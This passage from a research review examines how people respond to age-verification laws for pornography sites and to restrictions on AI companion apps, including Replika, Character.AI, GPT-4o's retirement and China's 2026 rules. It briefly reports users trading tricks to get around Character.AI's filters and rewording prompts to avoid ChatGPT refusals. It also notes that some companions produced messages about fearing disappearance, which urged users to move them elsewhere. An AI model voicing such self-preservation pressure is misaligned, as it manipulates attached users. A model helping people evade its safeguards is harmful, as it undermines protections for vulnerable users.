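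The VPN figure is an inference, however, because the Comscore data don't show whether a VPN was on. Brown and colleagues count all remaining time on restricted sites as circumvention, including any time spent by people who passed a site's age check. Some people may also have seen Pornhub's block notice and left, or lived in a different state from the one on record. The researchers repeated the analysis with devices whose state they knew more reliably and got similar results.

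They also argue that accidental visits would have faded with time, and that they see no such trend. Their averages are less clear. Pornhub lost 0.58 minutes a week in the first month and 0.76 in the second, which could mean that some early traffic was accidental. But the first month includes the week each block began, and Pornhub was still open for part of that week in many states, which may explain most of the difference.

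The shares measure hours rather than users. The heaviest third of adult-site users, about one device in nine, averaged 37 minutes a week and accounted for roughly 95% of all the time in the panel. If many occasional visitors gave up at the block, most people might have stopped even though most of the hours continued.

Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 adult sites outside the main three and found no meaningful shift to fringe sites beyond the top 25, although critics often warn that age checks push people towards the worst sites. Nearly all the browsing time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. This is only partly reassuring, because those two sites are among the biggest in the market and were still open without checks, so nobody needed to look further. A law on AI companions that every large app obeyed would leave users with smaller and less familiar alternatives.

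Some of the 10 hours that seemed to end may have moved to platforms outside the study's adult-site category, which leaves out Reddit, with its large pornographic communities, and OnlyFans, which counts as social media. Estimated time on Reddit and TikTok rose after the blocks, but these estimates are imprecise, and the combined change across the social platforms the researchers checked was less than half the drop in time on adult sites.

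Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their total time on adult sites by less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them turned to VPNs. Some users circumvented the blocks and others switched sites, on both computers and mobile devices. Total time did not fall by more than 15% in any group.

About 87% of the devices in the panel were computers, although Pornhub reports that 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The phones and tablets were used far more heavily for pornography and supplied over half of the recorded minutes, which makes the imbalance less serious. A bigger gap is private browsing, which the software can't record. Private mode doesn't get anyone past a block, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between states, but people who always use it may respond differently. Panel members also know that a company is watching them.

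The study follows each state for only about two months after its restriction. Total time on all adult sites fell by 0.21 minutes a week in the first month and 0.50 in the second, or 8% of the earlier level. It is unknown whether the fall kept growing or people returned once they found an alternative.

### Why search data suggest a larger migration

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws through Google searches. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. These changes are measured against a synthetic control, a statistical composite of states without such laws, built to match the adopting states' earlier search trends. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), tested 3,200 estimates from different statistical choices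 and found the same pattern throughout.

The 51% fall for Pornhub and the 48% rise for XVideos are percentages of different starting amounts, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. In the Comscore panel, time on XVideos rose by about a third, but because XVideos was the smaller site, the increase was only 0.32 minutes a week per device, or about 7 of the original 100 hours.

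Another difficulty is that Google Trends doesn't publish the number of searches for a term. It scores each week from 0 to 100, where 100 is the week when the term made up its largest share of all searches. On this scale, Lang and colleagues find that Pornhub lost 440 points over three months and XVideos gained 362. A Pornhub point and an XVideos point stand for different numbers of searches, so dividing 362 by 440 doesn't show that 82% of the lost searches moved to XVideos.

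Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Regular visitors can type a site's address or use a bookmark, while newcomers have to look it up, so searches for XVideos could easily grow faster than the time people spend there. A search for a VPN might lead to a year of use or to none, and the person may have wanted it for something else. Google also locates searchers by their internet address, so if a Texan looks up Pornhub through a server in another state, the search doesn't count towards Texas.

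Search data are still useful for seeing which way users are moving. They are free and available almost immediately, and searches for the two sites closely track their estimated traffic. A regulator could watch searches for companion apps in the weeks after a rule takes effect, but would need a panel or survey to learn how many people had moved.

Louisiana's results are relevant to AI companion rules that would let users through after an age check instead of blocking them. Pornhub stayed open there to anyone who proved their age through a system that disclosed little more than whether they were over 18. Searches for Pornhub still dropped sharply, much as they did in the states it left altogether. Even an age check designed to protect privacy can evidently put off a large share of visitors.

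A third study, *Are You 18?* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), used traffic data to compare five states that had age-check laws with ten that did not, according to Brown and colleagues. It found that visits shifted from compliant to noncompliant sites and that total visits to 24 popular sites fell. All three studies found that some use moved, and the two that measured visits or time also found that some use stopped. Only the Comscore study could estimate how much continued through VPNs.

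Brown and colleagues also cite Madio and colleagues (2026), who studied an earlier change that Pornhub made itself. After a newspaper column about child sexual abuse material on the site, Pornhub removed every video from unverified sources, and some of its traffic moved to competitors. AI companion companies face a similar risk when they keep an app running but remove what some users came for.

### Britain after July 2025

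Britain's rules reached much more of the market. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required sites that host users' pornographic videos to run "highly effective" age checks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rule nationally. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that by June 2026 all ten of the most popular pornography sites had checks, as did 64 of the top 100, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British visitors.

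Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) includes XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American states, among the sites with age checks. They probably complied in Britain because one national regulator is harder to ignore than several states that must each go to court. Ofcom has opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. It has fined seven providers about £4.4m in total, including one fine of £1.35m, and prioritises sites that gain visitors by leaving out the checks.

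Traffic to the sites with checks fell steeply. Pornhub has reported a 77% fall in its British traffic, though it has some interest in publicising that figure because its parent company campaigns for checks on devices instead of websites. The Independent reported a 31% drop in Pornhub's unique visitors in one month. Ofcom estimates that daily visitors across about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third between the summer of 2025 and January 2026.

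That is far more than the 8% fall in the American panel, but the two figures measure different things. Ofcom adds up the visitors to each site, so a person who opens five sites in a day counts five times. If that person now verifies their age on one site and gives up the other four, their contribution to the estimate falls by 80%, even if they watch as much as before. The traffic data also exclude people who already had a VPN on when they started browsing. There is no comparison group because the whole country changed its rules at once.

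Part of the fall is probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity whose findings Ofcom cites, nearly half of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. People often misreport how much pornography they watch, but the British law covered all the largest sites, so it could plausibly have reduced viewing by more than the American laws did.

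VPN use rose sharply and then partly subsided. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey report for the British government, repeats Ofcom's figures, which show daily users of VPN apps doubling to about 1.5 million after the checks began and falling to 900,000 by November. That implies a lasting increase of around 150,000 people, or a fifth, which is less than the 40% that the Gambling Commission's update suggested. The apps' figures don't show who these people were or what they did with a VPN. Unlike most of the Americans, British adults could also pass a check. The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, though some were repeat checks on the same person, and the services included social media and dating apps.

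Ofcom compared 58 pornography sites and found that total traffic to the 17 that never introduced age checks stayed broadly stable. Ten of those 17 grew, however, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of sites with age checks in the top 100 has been falling because sites without them have become popular enough to displace them. With the biggest sites complying, smaller ones picked up at least some of the users who moved, which did not happen in the United States.

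Sites that check ages lose visitors, which gives small sites a reason not to comply. The median price of a check was only about 6p among the providers that gave Ofcom usable figures, but the lost traffic costs sites more, especially free ones that depend on advertising. About 90% of the busier sites had introduced checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited ones. Small companion apps that depend on advertising would have the same incentive not to comply.

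Checks are also patchy elsewhere. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) surveyed 154 adult sites in four European countries and describes major sites as delaying their checks or introducing them inconsistently. In the United States, researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check providers on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, although few of the sites that describe themselves as mainly adult used one. They also found the providers on over 500 sites in New York, which had no such mandate. Most of those sites had to check ages in other states and had apparently extended the checks to New York. Companion companies might do the same, in which case users would gain nothing by pretending to be in another state.

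### What remains unknown about minors

Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect children, but almost all the American evidence concerns adults. Comscore collects no data from children's devices, and Google Trends can't separate searches by age. Brown and colleagues found two indirect clues, which conflict. Young adults, whose habits are presumably closest to those of teenagers, cut back less than people aged 25 to 44. But on home computers, total time fell more in households with children than in those without. Some of the lost browsing may have been the children's, but it may equally have been their parents', who might be reluctant to install a VPN on a shared computer.

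Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom recorded the browsing of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, with their own and their parents' consent. In that time, 8% visited a pornography site. Half of these children opened only sites with age checks. Many of them probably left when asked for proof of age, since 65% of all visits lasted less than ten seconds. The other half, about 4% of the panel, opened at least one site without checks and most likely saw pornography there.

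The study can't show whether fewer children saw pornography after the law, because Ofcom changed its methods between the two rounds and advises against comparing their results. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round and used no other pornography site. In the second, he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without age checks. He was older by then, and five children are too few to support a general conclusion, but his case shows how a check can work on one site while a child's total exposure rises.

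Search engines made this easier. Most of the children who visited pornography sites had reached one directly from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tested general searches for pornography in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites with no protection. Google and Bing have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem. British officials face a very similar problem with illegal casinos.

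Ofcom's averages exclude one child who spent more time on pornography sites than all the other children combined. The child visited animated pornography sites on 23 of the 28 days, for an average of an hour and 23 minutes each day, and none of those sites checked ages. Nothing suggests that the law led the child to them. But a law on AI companions would have the same difficulty protecting a child who spends hours a day on an app that doesn't comply, and average figures would hide that failure.

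Ofcom's monitoring can also miss children while they use a VPN to avoid an age check. Turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switches off the tracking software, and 38% of the children who visited pornography sites used iPhones.

Surveys can cover some of what the software misses, if children answer honestly. BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, and 26% said they had ever used a VPN. Their most common reason was privacy. BMG Research estimates that 7% of all children use a VPN to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. A separate Ofcom survey found that 5% had used one in the past six months for restricted content or features.

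Choosing a different service was much more common. In the BMG survey, 37% of all children said they had deliberately picked a website, app or game because it had no age check. The question covered every kind of service and didn't measure how often they did this or whether the site they avoided was safer. Still, the result suggests that switching services could matter more than VPNs among children, the reverse of what Brown and colleagues found among adults.

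Many teenagers also come across pornography without visiting an adult site, and an age check on Pornhub does not prevent this. In the same survey, 16% of those aged 13 to 17 had seen explicit sexual content online in the previous three months, and more of them had seen it while scrolling than while searching for it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people aged 15 to 17. Ofcom's browsing panel stops at 14 and the American panel starts at 18, so neither recorded how they responded to age checks. They are also the minors most likely to know how to use a VPN. In the BMG survey, 31% of those aged 16 and 17 had used one, compared with 17% of those aged 11 and 12.

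## What companion users did when companies restricted their apps

A companion user may lose a particular character, which is harder to replace than the videos in the adult-site studies. The closest tests of how people respond to that loss are restrictions that companies chose to impose. Outside China, where new rules prompted the largest shutdowns, the main cases are Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, Character.AI's filters and its limits on under-18s, and OpenAI's withdrawal of the model GPT-4o.

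People used VPNs to get around Pornhub's state-by-state blocks, but a VPN doesn't help when a company changes an app for everyone. Users who won't accept the change have to find a way to make the app behave as it did before or go elsewhere.

### Replika, 2023

In February 2023 Replika, an app that gives each user one companion to customise, removed erotic roleplay without announcing it first. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision to outside regulatory and legal pressure. Users could still talk to the same companion, but the paper cites earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that the change could make a companion seem like a different being, and that some users mourned it and reported worse mental health.

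Some users went looking for a replacement. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from between 2017 and August 2025 in which people described a romance with an AI. Nearly all came from communities about Replika and Character.AI. About a quarter of the posts concerned platform rules, and complaints about filters often came with requests for or recommendations of other apps. Most recommendations were for apps with looser moderation. Several people had left a platform because they couldn't understand its changes or reach its staff, but they hadn't given up AI romance.

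The displacement hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but the study can't show how common it was. About 91% of the users in the study posted only once, so their posts don't show what they did next. People who gave up AI romance in 2023 also had little reason to post about it afterwards.

Users may be more likely to try to move to another service if they think their companion can exist outside the app. When another app, Soulmate, shut down after about a week's notice, the researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 of its users around that time. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that Banks found that users who thought of the companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who felt it belonged to the app grieved for it as they would for someone who had died.

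### Character.AI's filters and its limits on minors

Character.AI hosts millions of characters written by its users, and over several years it has tightened the filters on what those characters can say. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that Character.AI users frequent. Some people complained that characters forced sexual content on them, but far more complained that there was too little. Many described the filtering as inconsistent, and one said that within a few days it had begun to block cuddling and kissing.

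Some of these users stayed and tried to get around the filters. They swapped techniques on Reddit, asked for new ones and posted screenshots of their successes. Kieserman and colleagues suggest that tighter limits may send people to less regulated platforms, but they did not measure whether this happened.

Leaving Character.AI for another app should be easier than leaving Replika. A Character.AI character starts as a short written description, which its author can paste into another service. Many characters, including 39% of the most popular ones that the researchers examined, come from existing fiction, so fans can find the same character on more than one app. The popular characters mostly set up a particular scene rather than a long partnership, so a user who moves may have less shared history to lose.

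The company went much further with minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and it limited them to two hours a day until the change took effect on 25 November. Minors could keep their accounts.

It is unclear how many people this affected. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official Discord server, a chat forum, and found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17. The share of minors among all Character.AI users could be lower, because teenagers may be more likely to join a Discord server. eSafety also found that Character.AI relied mainly on stated ages, so a 15-year-old who had claimed to be 20 could have kept chatting unless the company identified them another way.

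*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives the clearest account of what teenagers said. It examined 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from people aged 13 to 17. Those who wrote about age restrictions described losing something that helped them cope, and wanted time to adjust and other sources of support. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent grief or distress.

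The researchers had no proof of anyone's age, so they used a language model to infer it from clues such as references to exams or parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of the posts with a teenage reference label.

None of this shows where the teenagers went. Chang and colleagues stopped collecting posts in August 2025 and Kieserman and colleagues in July, before the change. A teenager who wanted other support could have turned to a counsellor, an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT, or an app with no age limit, and each would have very different consequences.

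### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI never sold it as a companion, but many people who first used it for help with work or writing became attached to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI then restricted and retired the model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after protests. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

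The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between *exit*, leaving a service that gets worse, and *voice*, complaining in the hope of a change. Most of the public reaction to GPT-4o was voice. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found that about 27% of them expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for practical tasks. Few posts mentioned moving elsewhere, though one person wrote that it might be time to get used to Gemini. These posts are poor evidence of how many people left, because a campaign to keep a model attracts people who want to stay.

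The protest also succeeded at first, which gave users a reason to wait. OpenAI's announcement in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow mature content for verified adults gave them another, though OpenAI abandoned the plan the following March. A company can restore a feature it removed by choice, but not lawfully if a statute forbids the feature, so a legal restriction may push more people to leave than these episodes suggest.

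Interviews give a better idea of where people went. Between October and December 2025, Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had companions on general-purpose chatbots (*Large Language Lovers*, 2026). Six had moved a companion from ChatGPT, two of them to Grok and the others to Claude, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat and a local model. They generally copied their records of past conversations and the instructions defining the companion's personality into the new service. One said her companion on Grok used the same phrases but was "maybe a little less poetic".

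Some companions had produced messages about panic or a fear of disappearing, which probably encouraged their users to act. This is unusual, since products such as casino games don't generate messages urging customers to move them to another provider.

Five of the six who switched went to another large assistant run by an identifiable company. Under a law as broad as New York's, those moves would count as substitution, not displacement, as long as the new company complied. The choice of Grok is less reassuring because several interviewees praised its relative lack of restrictions. Only the person who chose a local model was no longer covered by any provider's safeguards.

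Other people stayed with ChatGPT and worked around its limits. They repeated phrases that brought back the companion's old manner, and one wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid a refusal. A few preferred GPT-5, including a survey respondent who was glad the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

Lee and colleagues conclude that disruptions rarely ended relationships. But they found their interviewees through companion communities and TikTok accounts about AI companionship, which would reach few people who had given up their companions. The interviews also took place before February 2026, so they don't cover what people did after OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

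The main Reddit community for people with AI partners, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, had over 27,000 members in the summer of 2025, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). Lee and colleagues later counted more than 75,000. This growth doesn't prove that companion use rose, because some members are onlookers and people can remain members after they stop using a companion. But it does make a mass departure from AI companionship unlikely.

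### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions at 19 services between February 2023 and May 2026, and sorted them into six types. They found the disruptions by searching for news about 79 apps with at least a million downloads each, and separately for services that had closed.

| Type of disruption | Example | Events | Removed or heavily restricted a way of relating to the companion | No adequate notice |
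|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, character or model | Soulmate's closure | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Change of the underlying model | Character.AI's new PipSqueak 2 model | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Removal of a feature | Replika's erotic roleplay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on the amount of use or saved history | Chai's 14-day limit on visible chats | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Limits on what users and companions can discuss | Character.AI's version for teenagers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
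| Loss of one way to reach the service | SpicyChat's removal from Apple's app store | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the 30 events happened for safety or compliance reasons, a category that includes app-store policies and copyright claims as well as laws. All five limits on conversation were in this group, and none came with adequate notice. Many of the new companion laws will require similar limits, but the long gap between passing a law and enforcing it gives companies time to warn users.

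To measure reactions, the researchers used the 19 events that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 companion communities, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used automated classifiers to detect signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking in each post. To measure two aspects of grief, they used a word list to score how emotionally intense the language was and how positive or negative it was.

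The researchers then ran an interrupted time-series analysis, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later figures depart from it. The model allows for a sudden jump on the day of the disruption and a change in slope afterwards. It uses Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for mood shifts unrelated to companions. It pools information across events so that a few noisy days in one small community don't dominate the result.

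After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8%, and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. Grief-related language also became more intense. The percentages are relative increases, so if 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

The estimates for suicidal expression and grief intensity are uncertain because both 95% intervals include zero. The interval for suicidal expression runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Do and colleagues still report both estimates because their statistical test allows, on average, at most 5% of findings to point in the wrong direction.

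The study compares events by four risk factors: whether they took away a way of relating to the companion, whether they affected a vulnerable group, whether users had adequate notice, and whether the company offered practical help such as exporting conversations or keeping the old model available. It doesn't estimate a separate reaction for each of the six types of event, some of which include only one or two events.

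Events that took away a way of relating to the companion were most consistently associated with distress. Adjusted for each community's earlier level and the other three factors, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher just after these events than after other events (interval 10% to 91%), and the odds of loneliness were 35% higher. Where the company offered no practical help, the odds of loneliness were 49% higher (interval 7% to 108%). Neither advance notice nor the group's vulnerability made a clear difference to the immediate reaction, but 19 events are too few to rule out an effect of either.

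When users lost a way of relating to their companion, they also used more positive grief language. This is harder to explain, but perhaps they were sharing fond memories.

These figures describe communities rather than individuals. If contented users go quiet after a change and upset ones post more, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody feels worse. The sample also favours controversial changes, because those that left users some access to the companion counted only if they had provoked a documented backlash. Some forms of distress eased over the next two weeks, but Do and colleagues note that users may have adapted, stopped or moved elsewhere. The study didn't track where anyone went.

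Even with those doubts, the results indicate that a restriction can distress people who stay with the app. Any estimate of the rule's total effect should include that distress, which a count of departing users would not capture.

### Talk of leaving is a poor measure of leaving

Most of this evidence comes from people who chose to write or talk about their companions, and they aren't typical users. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could retrieve only the top-ranked posts in the community they studied, which show what its members most liked to read. Eight of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and six described past trauma. People who used a companion casually and deleted it after an update are unlikely to appear in any of these samples.

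This selection can make departures look more common than they are, because some people threaten to leave and then stay, or less common, because others install another app without saying so. Loud protest may even be a sign that leaving is difficult, since earlier research that Lai reviews finds that users are more likely to protest together when they would lose a lot by leaving.

Research on banned Reddit communities shows that talk of moving and actual movement can differ widely. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) examines what happened on Voat, a rival site, after Reddit banned several groups. One was FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people and was banned in June 2015. The matching community on Voat had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after.

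Over the same period, the share of that activity that discussed moving between the sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. The number of such posts and comments rose from about 7 to about 260, but ordinary conversation grew much faster. A regulator who watched only the share would have concluded that interest in moving had collapsed. Keyword searches were also inaccurate. Only about a fifth of the items that Ahmed's strictest search flagged were about moving, and it missed 87% of those that were. Ahmed didn't match accounts across the two sites, so the surge in activity doesn't show how many people moved.

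Ahmed cites a 2021 study in which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined two Reddit communities, The_Donald and Incels, that moved to their own websites. Participation fell after the moves, but some of the content became more extreme.

A group can become more extreme on average even if no one changes their behavior. Imagine an app with 1,000 users, of whom 900 spend five hours a week on it and 100 spend 25 hours, for an average of seven. If a restriction drives 50 people from each group to an unregulated app and their habits stay the same, they will average 15 hours a week there. Anyone who studied only the new app would find alarmingly heavy use and might blame the app or the restriction for it.

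People can also change after they move and pick up views or habits that their old surroundings discouraged. That is probably a greater danger in a political forum, where members influence one another, than in a private conversation with a chatbot. But companion users have forums too, and an app without limits could encourage heavier use. To find out whether moving changed people, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they moved.

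According to Ahmed's summary of the Reddit research, many users left the site after the 2015 bans, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. Reddit has also quarantined some communities, making them harder to find without closing them. Quarantines barely changed how existing members behaved, but far fewer new people joined. A companion rule could have a similar effect, mostly benefiting people who never become attached to a companion and so never appear in a study of those who leave.

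## What happened when China's companion rules took effect in July 2026

Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI each changed only their own products, but in China one national law led three of the largest AI companies to remove companions within about two weeks of each other. Users who still wanted a companion had to find an app that was still operating under the law, get access to a foreign one, or build their own.

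### The timetable and the scale

China published the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Tencent was the first to remove custom personas, which Chinese companies call agents, taking them out of its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. On the night of Friday 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that their agents would go offline on 15 July. It attributed the change to "product function adjustments", according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). The next morning, Alibaba announced that Qwen would close humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and all its other agents on 15 July.

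The companies had 96 days to prepare for the Measures, but Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice and Qwen gave some of its users six. The Measures require advance notice of a closure but set no minimum period. They also require companies to let users copy their chat histories, but don't specify a format that another app could read. Doubao had no button to export everything. One woman who had talked to her agent for over a year would have had to select tens of thousands of messages one by one, according to *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026), an Economic Observer report that the business site Huxiu (虎嗅) republished.

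Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, compiled what the main services did from company notices and press reports.

| Service | What changed | What happened to existing companions |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Agents closed on 30 June | Chats disappeared from view at the closure |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Agents closed on 15 July | Users could view and save their records until 15 October |
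| Qwen (Alibaba) | Agents closed on 10 and 15 July | Access to settings and chats ended at the closure |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Stayed open, with two-hour reminders and blocks on minors | Companions remained |
| Xingye (MiniMax) | Stayed open, with fewer agents for minors and none from 22:00 to 06:00 | Companions remained |
| Zhumengdao (China Literature) | Stayed open and announced a review of existing content | Companions remained, subject to the review |

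After 15 October, Doubao users could no longer view or recover their records in the app. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) calls that date the deadline for permanent deletion.

Nobody has published the number of people who lost a companion. The last count of Doubao's agents dates from May 2024, when the app had over 8 million of them and 26 million monthly users, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Doubao's monthly audience has since grown more than tenfold, but many of those users never used an agent, and many agents weren't companions. Over 20 million people had talked to Owen, an official agent that taught English, while a successful user-made character might draw nearly 180,000, according to *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？*, an article on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体).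 One user guessed, in an interview with the site's reporter, that tens of millions of people might be about to lose their online lovers.

### Why the largest companies closed more than the law required

The Measures still allow adults to have virtual partners and relatives. Tutoring, customer service and work tools are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. Doubao and Qwen nevertheless closed every agent, including the tutors.

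A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause. Doubao had too many user-made agents for too many different purposes to vet them all before and during conversations. Users could also turn a harmless agent into a companion, and some had started romances with agents meant for practising spoken English. The rule's wording made this harder to manage because, as Just Security points out, it largely leaves companies to judge what counts as "sustained emotional interaction". A company that removed only its romantic characters could still have broken the rule because of a tutor.

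The maximum fine is trivial for ByteDance, but a scandal or an order to suspend service could have damaged an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. The lawyer He Qianggao told the Economic Observer that physical separation was the cleanest solution, because a single app with both an assistant and companions has to satisfy two sets of rules with one set of controls. ByteDance already had a separate companion app, Maoxiang, where any penalty would do far less damage.

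Companions were also expensive to run. A question to an assistant usually takes three to five exchanges, but a companion chat can take a hundred or more, and the model has to process a long history to keep up the relationship. Doubao offered its companions for free, while Maoxiang sells subscriptions and extras that help cover the cost.

That led many users to suspect ByteDance had used the law as an excuse to push them towards a paid app. 钛媒体 tried to trace screenshots that supposedly proved this, but most posters had copied them from someone else. The theory also doesn't explain why Alibaba and Tencent closed their agents in the same fortnight, since neither stood to gain from sending people to Maoxiang. Cost probably made the decision easier for all three, but the timing suggests the Measures prompted it.

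MiniMax made the opposite choice. It told the Economic Observer that it had drawn up a compliance plan for Xingye and expected no major changes. Companions are Xingye's whole business, whereas Doubao offered them as a free extra. If American companies reason the same way, a law as broad as New York's could lead them to drop persona features from general assistants, leaving the market to specialised apps whose business depends on companions.

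### Where users went

ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, where they could transfer some of an agent's data but not its memory of past conversations. Many were angry, and one-star reviews filled Maoxiang's app store pages. One person told the Economic Observer that they ran out of in-app energy after 15 to 20 minutes. To continue, they could wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan (about US$3.70) a month, and they gave up on the app. A Maoxiang user interviewed by 钛媒体 thought the anger was unfair, because basic chat is free and any new character takes time to get to know.

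Smaller companies, including Xingye, tried to attract users with "one-click" moving tools and promises that they would never lose contact with their companions again. One person who had left Doubao for Xingye said they no longer trusted big companies, but small ones were at least willing to take people in.

The available figures do not show a mass migration to Maoxiang. In May, before the closures, it averaged 257,000 daily users, compared with 301,000 for Xingye. 虎嗅's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026), an article from 20 October, puts Maoxiang's monthly users at between one and two million for most of its existence and says they were roughly stable over the past year. If 3 million Doubao users, fewer than one in a hundred, had a companion there that they cared about, and half of them had moved to Maoxiang and stayed, its monthly users would have roughly doubled. Several hundred thousand newcomers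 could fit within the published range, especially if other users left at the same time, but a lasting influx of millions probably could not.

Some people may have stayed with Doubao, whose default assistant remained after the agents were gone. Millions had already been confiding in that assistant. QuestMobile, a market research company, put Doubao at 382 million monthly users in May (TechNode, 2026) and 419 million in September (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*). Over the same period, Qwen fell from 167 million to 158 million.

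Another data company, Xsignal, recorded a much sharper fall for Qwen, of 14.55% in July alone. The closure may not explain this fall. 杜 and 罗 (2026) report in *AI App月报* that DeepSeek lost 15.9% in the same month, and nobody lists DeepSeek among the apps that closed their agents. These totals are also a poor guide to companion use, because someone who lost a companion in July and now opens Doubao once a month to translate a menu still counts as a user.

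Many others probably just stopped. An entrepreneur who had run a companion app, mostly for users abroad, told the Economic Observer that most people weren't deeply attached. Many opened one character after another each day and said little or nothing to any of them. Among people who wanted roleplay or emotional support rather than sex, at most about 30% came back the next day. If Doubao's users were similar, the closure ended a lot of casual use that had little to do with dependence.

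Reports of people moving to foreign services are scarcer. A student told DT Business Observer, in an article published in 虎嗅, that she now used Gemini, but her complaint about Maoxiang, the app she had left, was that its writing had become dull. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes people who uploaded their chat histories to other apps to revive their partners, but it doesn't name the apps.

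### Rebuilding a companion

The fullest account of what people tried comes from Yuan and colleagues, who studied posts on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, from 10 April to 10 August. They ran 55 searches, pairing each of five terms for the event with each of eleven for companionship, and collected 4,035 posts with images. They then used an AI model running on their own computers to select the relevant posts, which left 1,556. Its selections matched human judgement on 94.5% of 200 test posts.

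The researchers drew a random sample of 120 of these posts, spread across the weeks before, during and after the shutdown. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts had disappeared, leaving 89 with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Two people independently labelled about a third of this material using 21 codes, such as moving to another platform or waiting for the companion to return. Their agreement averaged 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

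Users often tried several things at once. Some left their old account untouched in case ByteDance reversed its decision, while testing a copy of the companion in another app. They moved over character descriptions, chat histories, pictures and voice recordings, rewrote the instructions, then checked what the companion could recall. Others cancelled subscriptions, deleted apps or said goodbye to their companions.

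Moving the records often failed to restore the companion. Some apps stored the imported history but didn't use it in conversation, and one user's companion referred to events that had never happened. Another user found that the companion's manner had changed and compared it to losing a lover for a second time. But one person reported that conversation flowed naturally after the move and that the details of earlier chats had survived. Another rebuilt the character, model and shared memories elsewhere and felt that the companion had returned.

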